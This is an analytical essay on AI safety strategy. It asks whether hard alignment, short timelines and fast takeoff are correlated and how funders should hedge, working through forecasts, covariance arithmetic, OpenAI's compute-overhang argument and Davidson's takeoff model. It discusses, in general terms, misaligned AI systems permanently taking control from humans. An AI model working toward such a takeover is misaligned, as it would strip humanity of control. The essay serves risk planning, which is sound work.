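# Does hard alignment go with short timelines or fast takeoff, and how should AI safety work hedge?

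## Alignment difficulty, timelines and takeoff speed: what the terms mean

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what the people who build and use them intend. Engineers create today's leading AI systems by training a large network on data and on rewards for good answers, so they can't find out what a system will do by reading its code, as they could with an ordinary program. They test it instead, but a system can pass every test and still behave differently in a situation the tests left out. A system is misaligned if it works towards something other than what people meant it to do.

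A weak misaligned system can do only limited harm, so much alignment research focuses on far more capable systems and the possibility that misaligned ones might permanently take control from humans. Takeover risk is the probability of that outcome, whether or not people survive it. The phrase "losing control" can confuse even specialists. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, records an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something as mild as a gradual loss of influence.

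Funders and researchers who want to lower the risk of AI takeover are unsure how hard alignment is, how soon very capable AI will arrive, and how fast it will improve after that. They also have to decide whether these uncertainties are related. If hard alignment, early arrival and fast improvement tend to occur together, the worst case, in which all three happen, is more likely than it would be if they were unrelated. That may change where additional researchers and funding should go.

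### Timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines are a probability distribution over when a stated AI milestone will arrive. A person with short timelines puts much of the probability in the next few years. The milestone has to be stated because people use popular terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean very different things. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites a piece in *Nature* which argued that current systems already count as AGI, while other forecasters put AGI decades away.

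The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones for AI capability. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks.

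Ord instead picks his milestone by its effects. His "transformative AI" could take over the world if it were misaligned, and it doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chooses that point because most plans need to produce results before then. Zvi lists another possible milestone, the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. That is the real deadline for safety work, but it is also the hardest to put a date on, since it could pass without anyone noticing.

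Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows from roughly human level to far beyond it. Forecasters measure it as the time between two milestones. Astral Codex Ten (2023) discussed a forecast of about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In its August 2026 forecasts, the AI Futures Project measured from the Automated Coder to the Top-Expert-Dominating AI. There is no agreed line between fast and slow, but "fast" usually means months to about a year, and "slow" means several years or more.

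The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research that produces better systems, which then do the research faster. But a better algorithm has no effect until someone trains a model with it, and when the AI Futures Project added this delay to its model, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, also gave a 25% chance that hidden bottlenecks rule out any takeoff shorter than six months. The model leaves out the automation of chip research and production, which would shorten takeoff, so he capped its length at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations. The resulting forecast is one person's view, and it still ranges from under six months to more than a decade.

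Short timelines can go with fast takeoff simply because of how timelines are defined. Suppose the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028. The Top-Expert-Dominating AI then arrives in mid-2029 if takeoff lasts one year, or in mid-2033 if it lasts five. Timelines to the later milestone include the takeoff itself, so a faster takeoff makes them shorter. A link between timelines and takeoff speed is therefore informative about the world only if timelines are measured to a milestone at or before the start of takeoff.

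### Intrinsic and effective difficulty

"Alignment is hard" can refer to intrinsic or effective difficulty. Intrinsic difficulty is how much work it takes to make a given kind of AI system reliably do what people intend, regardless of how much time is available. Effective difficulty is how large that work is relative to the time, people and AI help available before the deadline.

Take one research problem, a dependable lie detector for AI: a method that reads a network's internal computations and flags answers that the network encodes as false. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the problem takes 600 researcher-years and that 100 people work on it. If the systems that need the detector arrive in three years, those people will have put in 300 researcher-years, half of what the problem requires. If the systems arrive in fifteen years, the same group will have put in 1,500, two and a half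 times the requirement. The intrinsic difficulty is 600 researcher-years in both cases. One simple way to express the effective difficulty is as a ratio:

effective difficulty = work needed ÷ (people × years × boost from AI tools)

Without a boost from AI tools, the ratio is 600 ÷ 300 = 2 for the three-year deadline and 600 ÷ 1,500 = 0.4 for the fifteen-year one. A ratio above 1 means the work will not be finished in time. Doubling the staff, or using AI tools that double each researcher's output, would lower the three-year ratio to 1.

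Even that may be too hopeful, because some work has to happen in sequence. If the detector takes ten six-month experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before, the problem takes five years however many people join. Extra staff would not make a three-year deadline achievable, although AI tools might if they shortened the experiments.

So short timelines raise effective difficulty by definition, because they put fewer years in the denominator. A faster takeoff enters the same formula by shortening the period in which AI systems are good enough to help with alignment research but can't yet take over. Neither effect changes the 600. Whether worlds with short timelines also have higher intrinsic difficulty is a separate, empirical question, and the answer depends on what kinds of AI arrive early and late. A system built by 2028 will probably resemble today's, while one built in 2045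 may rest on a different design that needs either more alignment work or less.

A planner can easily count the lack of time twice. Suppose she calculates that, in the three-year case, the ratio of work needed to work available is 2. She then remembers hearing that short-timeline worlds are "the hard ones" and raises the work needed from 600 researcher-years to 1,200, which makes the ratio 4. The increase is reasonable if she has evidence that early AI systems are of a kind that takes more work to align. If her only reason is that three years is a short time, she is double counting, because the ratio of 2 already reflects how little work can be done in three years.

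It is easy to make this mistake without noticing, because much of the writing on the subject gives only the combined result. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warn that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher if one arrives in 2027. Zvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it that year, and he concludes that "we need more time". Both are judgements of effective difficulty, and both may be right. But they fit a moderate problem with a very near deadline just as well as a problem so hard that researchers couldn't solve it in decades. A planner who treats such a statement as evidence of intrinsic difficulty, and then adds a penalty for the short deadline, counts the deadline twice.

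### The three correlations

Alignment difficulty, timelines and takeoff speed are all uncertain, and whether they are correlated is a separate question for each of the three pairs. These correlations are in a planner's beliefs, since there is only one history and nobody can compute a coefficient from a sample of takeoffs. Saying that short timelines go with hard alignment means that a planner who learned for certain that timelines were short should then think hard alignment more likely than before.

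Timelines and takeoff speed have a common cause, since AI that speeds up AI research both brings the first milestones closer and shortens the gaps between later ones. For example, in the November 2026 forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, the same piece of evidence led them to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and to give substantial odds that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything by the end of that year.

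The open question about takeoff speed and difficulty is whether the kind of AI that improves fastest also takes the most work to align. The definition of effective difficulty already accounts for the fact that a fast takeoff leaves less time for that work.

Hard alignment could go with long timelines, the opposite of the correlation people fear. In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, Halstead thought it plausible that alignment would hold up the Automated Coder milestone. A company cannot dismiss its engineers if it cannot trust the code its AI systems produce, so harder alignment would delay the milestone. He added that current trends should already reflect some of this, so it may not move the forecast much. A deliberate slowdown prompted by visible trouble with alignment would also lengthen timelines. Published timelines can miss such a slowdown altogether, because the AI Futures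 Project forecasts what happens if companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

A planner needs all three correlations, because two of them do not settle the third. Suppose that short timelines correlate with fast takeoff at 0.5, and fast takeoff with hard alignment also at 0.5. It is tempting to conclude that short timelines must go with hard alignment. In fact the third correlation can lie anywhere in the range

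r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) = 0.25 ± 0.75,

that is, from −0.5 to 1. The first two force the third to be positive only when both are strong, above about 0.71 if they are equal. And even all three do not quite fix the probability of the worst combination. If hard, short and fast each have a 50% chance and no pair correlates at all, the chance of getting all three together can still be anything from 0 to 25%, depending on how the three interact. Full independence would make it 12.5%.

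### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts published in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. On July 26, the public forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which must meet stricter conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reported 2050 as the median expert's year for AGI. It counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the institute's expert panel agree that it exists, and the 2050 figure is conditional on this happening before 2100. Ord's median for transformative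 AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

Differences in the milestones explain some of this, but not the widest gap. The first group gives roughly even odds that an AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, even though that milestone sounds at least as demanding as anything an expert panel would require before calling a system AGI.

Forecasts have also moved quickly within the year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he expected it in 2027. Eli Lifland's median for the same milestone went from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest cause was a November 5 report from METR, a research group that measures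 AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that the speed-up due to AI was 1.7-fold. In August, even the fastest of their model's forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

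That relies heavily on one report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate, which is based on scores in well-specified tests. Naam distrusts such tests in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that tasks a program can mark right or wrong are tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, with the gap growing. Zvi thinks the shift towards shorter timelines is in the right direction, but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

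Forecasts of long timelines also have a weak record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Eighteen months of results cannot settle a question about 2050, but they make it hard to treat late dates as the cautious default. 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and judged none of them especially reliable.

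### Leverage and hedging

A planner who doesn't know which scenario is real can still compare them by leverage, which is how much an extra unit of effort would improve the expected outcome if a given scenario were real. Leverage depends on the success curve, which gives the probability of a good outcome as a function of total preparation. People usually draw this curve as an S, because extra effort helps little when the problem is either far from solved or already solved. Leverage is the slope of the curve, so it is greatest in the middle. It also depends on neglectedness, meaning how little other effort a scenario will receive before its outcome is decided. If AI arrives in 2028, few people will have had time to work on safety, so one more may make a large difference. If it arrives in 2045, thousands may have joined by then. But an early, neglected scenario can still have low leverage if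 it is so far down the flat left end of the curve that extra work barely changes the probability of a good outcome.

Hedging means putting effort into a scenario that is not the most likely one because effort there has high leverage. In Forethought's essay, Ord, who argues for spreading belief over a wide range of dates, describes the main case as work that leans towards short timelines somewhat more than their probability alone would warrant. The same reasoning can favour long timelines, for example when someone has a project that needs ten years but would then be worth many times the effort. Zvi rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that stake everything on 2027 with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

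## How a correlation changes the best allocation

Whether a correlation should change how a planner allocates money depends on what the money buys. Suppose, leaving takeoff speed aside for now, that timelines are either short or long and alignment is either intrinsically hard or easy. The planner puts 40% on short timelines and 40% on hard alignment. These probabilities, and all the payoffs that follow, are invented for illustration and keep the arithmetic simple.

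### The four cells

If timelines and difficulty are independent, the chance of short timelines and hard alignment together is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A correlation raises or lowers that figure by

c = P(short and hard) − P(short) × P(hard),

which statisticians call the covariance. Dividing c by the product of the two standard deviations, here 0.24, gives the correlation coefficient. So a correlation of +0.5 means that c is 0.12, and a correlation of −0.5 means that c is −0.12.

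| Cell | Independent | Correlation +0.5 | Correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and hard | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Short and easy | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Long and hard | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Long and easy | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

In every column, the two short cells still add up to 0.4, and so do the two hard cells. Changing the correlation only moves probability between the mixed cells and the matched ones. *Increasing Generalized Correlation* (Epstein and Tanny, 1980) uses this kind of shift to define when one pair of variables is more correlated than another.

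A correlation of +0.5 raises the chance of the worst case, short and hard, from 16% to 28% (top row), which is usually what people who worry that bad things go together have in mind. It also raises the chance of the best case, long and easy, by the same 12 points, so the planner's overall outlook may hardly change. Suppose the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 10% in the short-and-hard cell, 60% in each mixed cell and 90% in the long-and-easy cell. Her overall chance is then 62.8% under independence, 60.4% at a correlation of +0.5 and 65.2% at −0.5. If the chance in each mixed cell were 50%, her overall chance would be 58% at any correlation.

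### What the correlation does to the value of a project

Now take a single piece of work and let m be its payoff in each cell, measured as the percentage points it adds to the chance of avoiding takeover. Its expected value is the sum of the four payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its cell. Compared with independence, the matched cells have each gained c and the mixed cells have each lost c, so

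expected value = value under independence + c × (m_SH − m_SE − m_LH + m_LE),

where S and L stand for short and long, and H and E for hard and easy.

The bracket is easier to read as (m_SH − m_SE) − (m_LH − m_LE). The first difference is how much more the work achieves if alignment is hard than if it is easy, given short timelines. The second is the same difference given long timelines. If the two are equal, the bracket is zero and the correlation changes nothing.

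Correlation between short timelines and hard alignment doesn't change a grant's expected value when the payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on timelines and another that depends only on difficulty. Suppose a grant pays for a rapid-response team, which adds one point if timelines are short, and a theory group, which adds one point if alignment is hard. If both conditions hold, the grant adds two points. If each condition has a probability of 0.4, the grant's expected value is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 points, however often the two conditions coincide. Epstein and Tanny prove that additive payoffs are the only ones for which correlation never matters.

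Other projects depend on the combination:

| Project | Payoff in SH, SE, LH, LE | Independent | Correlation +0.5 | Correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part grant | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Emergency plan | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Standard research programme | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

The emergency plan might be a set of procedures for a company that has to deploy AI systems in 2028 even though nobody trusts them. It is useful only if AI comes early and is hard to align, so short timelines and hard alignment are complements for this project. *The Supermodular Stochastic Ordering* (Meyer and Strulovici, 2013) explains that two things are complements when increasing both is worth more than the sum of increasing each alone. A positive correlation between the two makes such a project more valuable.

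The same correlation makes the standard research programme less valuable. The programme makes a difference when there is exactly one obstacle, either a hard problem or a short deadline. It falls too far short to help when there are both, and the problem gets solved without it when there is neither. An S-shaped success curve, which Cook and Corlouer assume in their 2022 spending model, naturally produces this pattern. A planner who becomes convinced that short timelines and hard alignment go together could therefore be right to conclude that her existing research programme is worth half of what she thought.

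A short deadline makes a hard alignment problem harder to solve in time, and the payoffs should account for that. The covariance between difficulty and timelines should reflect only evidence that early AI is intrinsically harder or easier to align than late AI. If it also includes the time pressure, the planner counts the deadline twice.

The grid also simplifies the correlation. For two yes-or-no variables, c fully describes how they are related. Dates and degrees of difficulty are not yes-or-no, and Epstein and Tanny show that for general variables the covariance is enough to determine how their relationship affects the expected payoff only if the interaction in the payoff is a simple product of the two. Two planners could both report a correlation of +0.5 although one thinks that only AI built before 2028 is unusually hard to align, while the other expects difficulty to decline steadily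 until 2050. A project that finishes in 2030 is worth much less to the first planner. Their coefficients would also change if they measured time on a logarithmic scale instead of in years. It is safer to ask a forecaster for the chance of hard alignment at several arrival dates than for a single correlation.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose next that each project helps in only one cell, and the planner has to divide a fixed budget among the four. The best split depends on how quickly returns fall as a cell gets more money. Assume returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort in a cell adds the same amount to the chance of success there. Cotton-Barratt expects this to be roughly true when people have very little idea how hard a problem is (*Allocating risk mitigation across time*, 2015).

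With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar in a cell is worth

probability × leverage ÷ money already there.

Under the best split, the last dollar in each cell achieves the same amount, since otherwise moving money between cells would achieve more. This means funding each cell in proportion to its probability times its leverage, with leverage compared at equal levels of funding.

If leverage in the short-and-hard cell is twice what it is elsewhere, the calculation under independence is 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 for that cell and 0.84 for the other three together. Its share is 0.32 ÷ 1.16, or 28%. The same sum gives the rest of this table:

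| Leverage in the short-and-hard cell | Share if independent | Share at +0.5 | Share at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the others | 28% | 44% | 8% |
| Equal to the others | 16% | 28% | 4% |
| One fifth of the others | 4% | 7% | 1% |

In the middle row, each share equals the probability of the cell. Leverage changes down each column, and it alone determines whether the worst combination gets a larger or smaller share of the money than its probability. Even a strong positive correlation can't justify a share above that probability by itself. At a correlation of +0.5 and one-fifth leverage, the planner thinks the short-and-hard case is 28% likely but gives it only 7% of the money.

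The correlation still matters a good deal, since going from independence to +0.5 raises the share as much as doubling the leverage would. If leverage is double and the correlation between timelines and difficulty is +0.5, but the planner divides her money as though the two were independent, she does as well as someone who split it correctly but had 12% less. If the two are independent, but she assumes double leverage when it is actually one fifth, the mistake is equivalent to losing 18% of her budget. With logarithmic returns, neither mistake is disastrous as long as every cell gets some money.

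The best allocation can be quite different if returns follow another curve. If returns never fell, the whole budget would go to the cell with the highest probability times leverage. With double leverage in the short-and-hard cell, that means the long-and-easy cell under independence (0.36 against 0.32) and the short-and-hard cell at a correlation of +0.5 (0.56 against 0.48). A modest change in the correlation could therefore move the whole budget. If returns fell faster than logarithmically, so that each doubling of spending achieved half as much as the one before, the short-and-hard shares at correlations of 0, +0.5 and −0.5 would be 26%, 35% and 14% instead of 28%, 44% and 8%. With an S-shaped curve, no proportional rule applies, and it can be right to leave a cell unfunded.

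The shares also describe everyone's combined effort, including effort that arrives later. A small donor should compare the target with what others are doing and put her money where the shortfall matters most. If the right total for the short-and-hard case is 28% and other funders already give it 35%, her next grant should go elsewhere, even though leverage there would be double if funding were equal. Existing funding already accounts for neglectedness, so she shouldn't also raise her leverage figure because few people are working on the problem.

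### Why this is not insurance

The reason to give extra money to work on an unlikely disaster is different from the reason to buy insurance, though the two look similar. Suppose someone has $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $64,000. Her average loss is $6,400. If the value she gets from money is proportional to the square root of how much she has, she would pay up to $7,840 to remove the risk. The extra $1,440 comes from risk aversion, since losing a dollar hurts her more the less she has.

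A planner who cares only about whether an AI takeover happens has no equivalent reason to overpay. She faces only two outcomes, so her best plan is the one that makes takeover least likely. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, explain that with only two possible prizes, expected utility rises linearly with the probability of winning the better one, whatever the person's attitude to risk. A plan that cuts the probability of takeover by two percentage points is therefore twice as good as one that cuts it by one, however terrible she thinks a takeover would be.

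So a scenario isn't worth funding just because it looks bad. If two scenarios are equally likely, one with a 5% chance of success and the other with an 80% chance, and the same grant would add three percentage points in either, the planner should be indifferent between them. The first scenario has more room for improvement, but that only sets an upper limit on how much a grant can add. For example, no grant can add three points in a scenario that is already 99% safe.

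People don't always reason this way, even in simple settings. Economists have run auctions in which bidders earned a better chance at a fixed prize instead of cash, so risk aversion should have had no effect on their bids. In the results that Berg and colleagues pooled, people who had already taken part in cash auctions kept bidding above the risk-neutral prediction, and the gap grew by about 11 units for every 100 units an item was worth to them. Newcomers showed about half that tendency, which had nearly disappeared when they returned for a second set of auctions. Funders of AI safety could plausibly also carry over habits from ordinary financial risk, though they are not laboratory bidders.

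The planner spreads money across cells because each cell has diminishing returns, and she would do so even if she were indifferent to variability. By contrast, an investor diversifies partly to make her total wealth less variable, which correlated assets make harder because they tend to fall together.

Attitudes to risk can matter again if there are more than two outcomes. Someone allocating safety work may think a takeover that kills everyone is far worse than one that leaves people alive without power, or that some futures without a takeover are much better than others. She then has to value each outcome and decide whether she prefers a certain middling result to a gamble between the best and the worst. If she distrusts her own probabilities, she might also choose to guard against the least favourable estimate. Both positions are defensible, but each needs a justification beyond calling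 it "hedging".

### When one purchase helps in several cells

Few real projects help in only one cell. A dependable lie detector for AI, for example, would be useful with short or long timelines if it was ready in time. A general tool that adds one point in every cell is worth one point at any correlation. A higher correlation strengthens the case for specialising in the short-and-hard cell. To match the general tool, a project that helps only in that cell must add 25 points there at a correlation of −0.5, 6.25 if timelines and difficulty are independent, and about 3.6 at +0.5.

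Some purchases cover a whole row of the grid. Work that will be ready by 2028 helps if timelines are short, whether alignment turns out hard or easy. Let the planner choose only between short-timeline work and long-timeline work, and keep logarithmic returns. The short-timeline share is then:

| Leverage in the short-and-hard cell | Share if independent | Share at +0.5 | Share at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
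| Twice the others | 48% | 53% | 42% |
| One fifth of the others | 31% | 23% | 38% |

The correlation now matters much less. With double leverage, the short-timeline share ranges from 42% to 53%, whereas the share for the hard cell alone ranged from 8% to 44%. The range is narrower because the total probability of short timelines is 40% in every case, and the correlation only changes how much of that falls in the hard cell. If leverage were equal everywhere, the short-timeline share would be 40% at any correlation.

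The effect reverses when leverage is low, meaning that extra work can do little if AI is both early and hard to align. A positive correlation then puts more of the short-timeline probability in the case where money is least useful, so the planner should move money towards long timelines. The argument "short timelines are the hard ones, so work on short timelines" therefore holds only if effort still makes a large difference when timelines are short and alignment is hard.

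### Adding takeoff speed

Adding takeoff speed turns the four cells into eight, which can be pictured as the corners of a cube. The planner now needs a covariance for each of the three pairs and a fourth number for how much all three variables tend to coincide. Meyer and Strulovici build any increase in interdependence from elementary shifts of probability. With three yes-or-no variables there are six such shifts, one for each face of the cube. Each holds one variable fixed and makes the other two more likely to match. For example, hard alignment could go with fast takeoff if timelines are short but be unrelated to it if they are long.

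Suppose fast takeoff also has a 40% chance, and every pair has a correlation of +0.5. The chance of hard alignment, short timelines and fast takeoff together can then be anything from 16% to 28%. If leverage in that combination is double that in the other seven, it gets between 28% and 44% of the budget.

Takeoff speed matters most if it changes leverage. At a correlation of +0.5, the short-and-hard case has a probability of 28%, which might divide into 20% with a fast takeoff and 8% with a slow one. Suppose leverage is double the usual level if takeoff is slow enough for researchers to use AI help, and one fifth of the usual level if takeoff is fast. The slow version then gets 17% of the budget, about twice its probability. The fast version, which is the most dangerous of the eight combinations, gets 4%, about a fifth of its probability. A planner who used the two-by-two grid would see only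 their average, a short-and-hard case with leverage a little below normal. If takeoff speed had no effect on any payoff, she could safely ignore it.

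## OpenAI's 2023 case for short timelines and slow takeoff

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the company's strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He sorted possible futures into four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that many people at the company considered short timelines with slow takeoff the safest. They thought short timelines would make it easier for AI developers to coordinate, and would make a slow takeoff more likely because less unused computing power would have built up. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to solve the safety problem by experiment and give society time to adapt.

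OpenAI's preference for short timelines and slow takeoff makes sense only if a late start tends to bring a fast takeoff. Otherwise, long timelines with slow takeoff would look at least as good, because they would allow just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. OpenAI's view therefore implies that short timelines and fast takeoff are negatively correlated, which would be good news for anyone who expects AI soon.

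### The compute-overhang argument

A compute overhang exists when the world has far more computing power than AI developers are using. They can then suddenly use much more of it without waiting for new chips.

Chips improve even when AI developers are not ready to use them. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) cites an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. If AI developers paused for ten years, perhaps because of a moratorium on large training runs, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation by the end, after four doublings. A company that resumed work could make its training runs 16 times larger on the same budget, as fast as it could rent the machines. A company that had never paused would have made the same increase in small steps over those ten years, and could have seen how each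 generation of systems behaved before building the next.

The overhang also affects how many copies of an AI system a company can run. If AGI arrives late, its developer can run more copies at once and put them to work on AI research. Davidson's preferred assumptions, in his full report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, implied that there would be enough hardware to run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone could train one. He thought that if AGI needed very little compute to train, there might be too few copies at first to speed up research much.

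One weakness of the argument is that it treats the supply of chips as independent of AI. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced roughly five doublings in computation per dollar. He expected the resources going into that research to grow by about 17% a year once investors recognised AI's economic potential, up from about 4%. Delaying AI would therefore delay many of the better chips too, so the overhang would be smaller than a simple extrapolation suggests.

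Early developers can also have a hardware overhang. In 2023 even the largest training run used a tiny share of the world's chips. Davidson estimated that this share could still grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, but that by 2030 it could grow only another 10-fold to 100-fold. By that measure there was more unused hardware early on, while OpenAI's argument depends on the opposite being true.

Even if waiting does make takeoff faster, moving early gives up time before takeoff. Imagine that takeoff could either begin in five years and last four, or begin in ten years and last one. (The numbers are invented.) Let a year during takeoff be worth w ordinary years of preparation. Moving early is better only if

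5 + 4w > 10 + w,

so w has to be above about 1.7. It may well be, since researchers could experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones, and legislators usually act after they have seen a technology in use. But w would be lower for theoretical research that needs a long series of steps and little access to advanced systems.

Altman's point that shorter timelines seem to make coordination easier doesn't depend on hardware. In 2023 a handful of mostly Western companies led the field, and most of them acknowledged the risks. A later start could bring in more companies and countries. But having few competitors doesn't guarantee cooperation. OpenAI had a commercial reason to move fast, and ChatGPT's success arguably made its rivals hurry, which would have both shortened timelines and made coordination harder.

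### Why early AI could mean a faster takeoff

The opposing argument is that if AGI comes early, the reason may be that it is easier to build than most people expect, and needs less compute or fewer new ideas. The gap between merely useful AI and AGI would then be smaller too.

Davidson measured this distance in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of algorithms. If AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of the largest training run so far, the gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and AGI must be less than 1,000-fold. If AGI needs a billion times as much, that gap could be far larger, and developers would need more time to cross it.

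Davidson found evidence for both a small and a large gap between the training compute AI would need to do a fifth of today's work and the compute it would need to do all of it. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a similar increase in the size of an AI model would take about ten times the training compute, which suggests a small gap. But machines are much better suited to some tasks than to others, so AI could take over a fifth of the work long before the rest. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it on farms, with methods that brought them nowhere near automating all of it. Davidson's best guess was a 10,000-fold gap, with anything from 10-fold to 100 million-fold possible.

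Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives another reason to expect early takeoffs to be fast. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. A better algorithm can go into the next training run, while a better chip has to be designed and manufactured, and higher production may need new factories. Forethought expects AI to automate the work behind the quicker improvements first, so a takeoff in the late 2020s would rely mostly on software. If decades pass without a takeoff, software improvements were probably not enough, and a later takeoff would depend more on chip production.

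The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Altman meant the time from the first AGI to more powerful successors. Davidson's takeoff starts when AI could easily take over a fifth of cognitive work and ends when it could take over all of it, which is roughly where Altman's begins. If AGI is easy to build, the period before it is shorter, while a large stock of chips shortens the period after it. So if AGI comes early, progress could be fast beforehand and still relatively slow afterward. Davidson thought the period after AGI would probably last less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down, so it might be too short for most safety work even without a large stock of chips.

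### How a slow takeoff shortens timelines

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who made a well-known case for gradual takeoff in 2018, argued that slow takeoff makes AGI arrive sooner. In a slow takeoff, useful AI appears years before AGI. Researchers use it to do more research, and its earnings attract investment, so the remaining work goes faster. In a fast takeoff, AI provides little of this help until near the end, so an equally difficult AGI arrives later. In Davidson's model, with the difficulty of AGI held fixed, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three years.

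This seems to contradict the argument that easy AGI arrives both early and fast, but both can be true. The dates below are invented, apart from the trade-off of two years for three:

| AGI is | Progress is | Takeoff begins | Takeoff lasts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gradual | 2029 | 3 years | 2032 |
| Easy | Abrupt | 2034 | 1 year | 2035 |
| Hard | Gradual | 2036 | 7 years | 2043 |
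| Hard | Abrupt | 2041 | 5 years | 2046 |

For a given difficulty, the slower takeoff ends three years earlier, as Christiano's argument implies. But takeoff is earlier and shorter in the easy worlds than in the hard ones. If all four rows are equally likely, the correlation between the year takeoff ends and the length of takeoff is +0.75, so early arrival goes with fast takeoff. Part of this correlation follows by definition, because a shorter takeoff ends sooner. If we use the year takeoff begins instead, the correlation drops to +0.47.

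Whether short timelines go with slow or fast takeoff depends on what forecasters are unsure about. In the table, most of the spread in dates comes from differences in how difficult AGI is. If forecasters knew the difficulty and were unsure only whether progress would be gradual, an early date would be evidence of a slow takeoff, and OpenAI's conclusion would be right even if the overhang argument were wrong.

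A planner weighting scenarios needs the overall correlation, since she doesn't know how hard AGI is to build. A company deciding what to release needs Christiano's causal point, because its decisions can make progress more gradual but cannot change how hard AGI is to build.

### Davidson's model

The three-year takeoff forecast that Astral Codex Ten discussed came from Davidson's model. The model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the quality of the algorithms, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, including some in AI research and chip design, so algorithms and computation per dollar improve faster.

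With human effort alone, a simple version of the model increased effective compute by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. A 10,000-fold gap is four orders of magnitude, so takeoff lasted eight years. When Davidson included AI's own contribution and modelled investment in more detail, his best guesses for the inputs gave five years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, and repeated the exercise assuming that AGI needs much less compute:

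| | AGI needs more compute | AGI needs less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Median operations to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | 10³⁶ | 10³¹ |
| Median date when AI can automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | Late 2033 |
| Length of takeoff in the whole economy: median (10th to 90th percentile) | 2.9 years (0.8 to 12.5) | 1.7 years (0.5 to 6.1) |
| Length of takeoff in software and hardware research: median (10th to 90th percentile) | 4.3 years (1.6 to 14.6) | 3.7 years (1.7 to 9.1) |

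Making AGI easier brought full automation forward by almost ten years and shortened the median takeoff in the whole economy by about two fifths. The median takeoff in research shortened by only about a seventh, and the fastest tenth of research takeoffs were no faster than before. Safety planners have good reason to care more about the research measure, because AI that automates research drives the progress that follows. On that measure, short timelines make a takeoff of ten years or more less likely but hardly change the chance of one shorter than two years.

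Some of the correlation came from Davidson's assumptions about his inputs. He assumed that a higher compute requirement for AGI tends to go with a wider gap and with slower growth in investment. Both assumptions are reasonable, but he thought he had probably set the correlations between his inputs too high.

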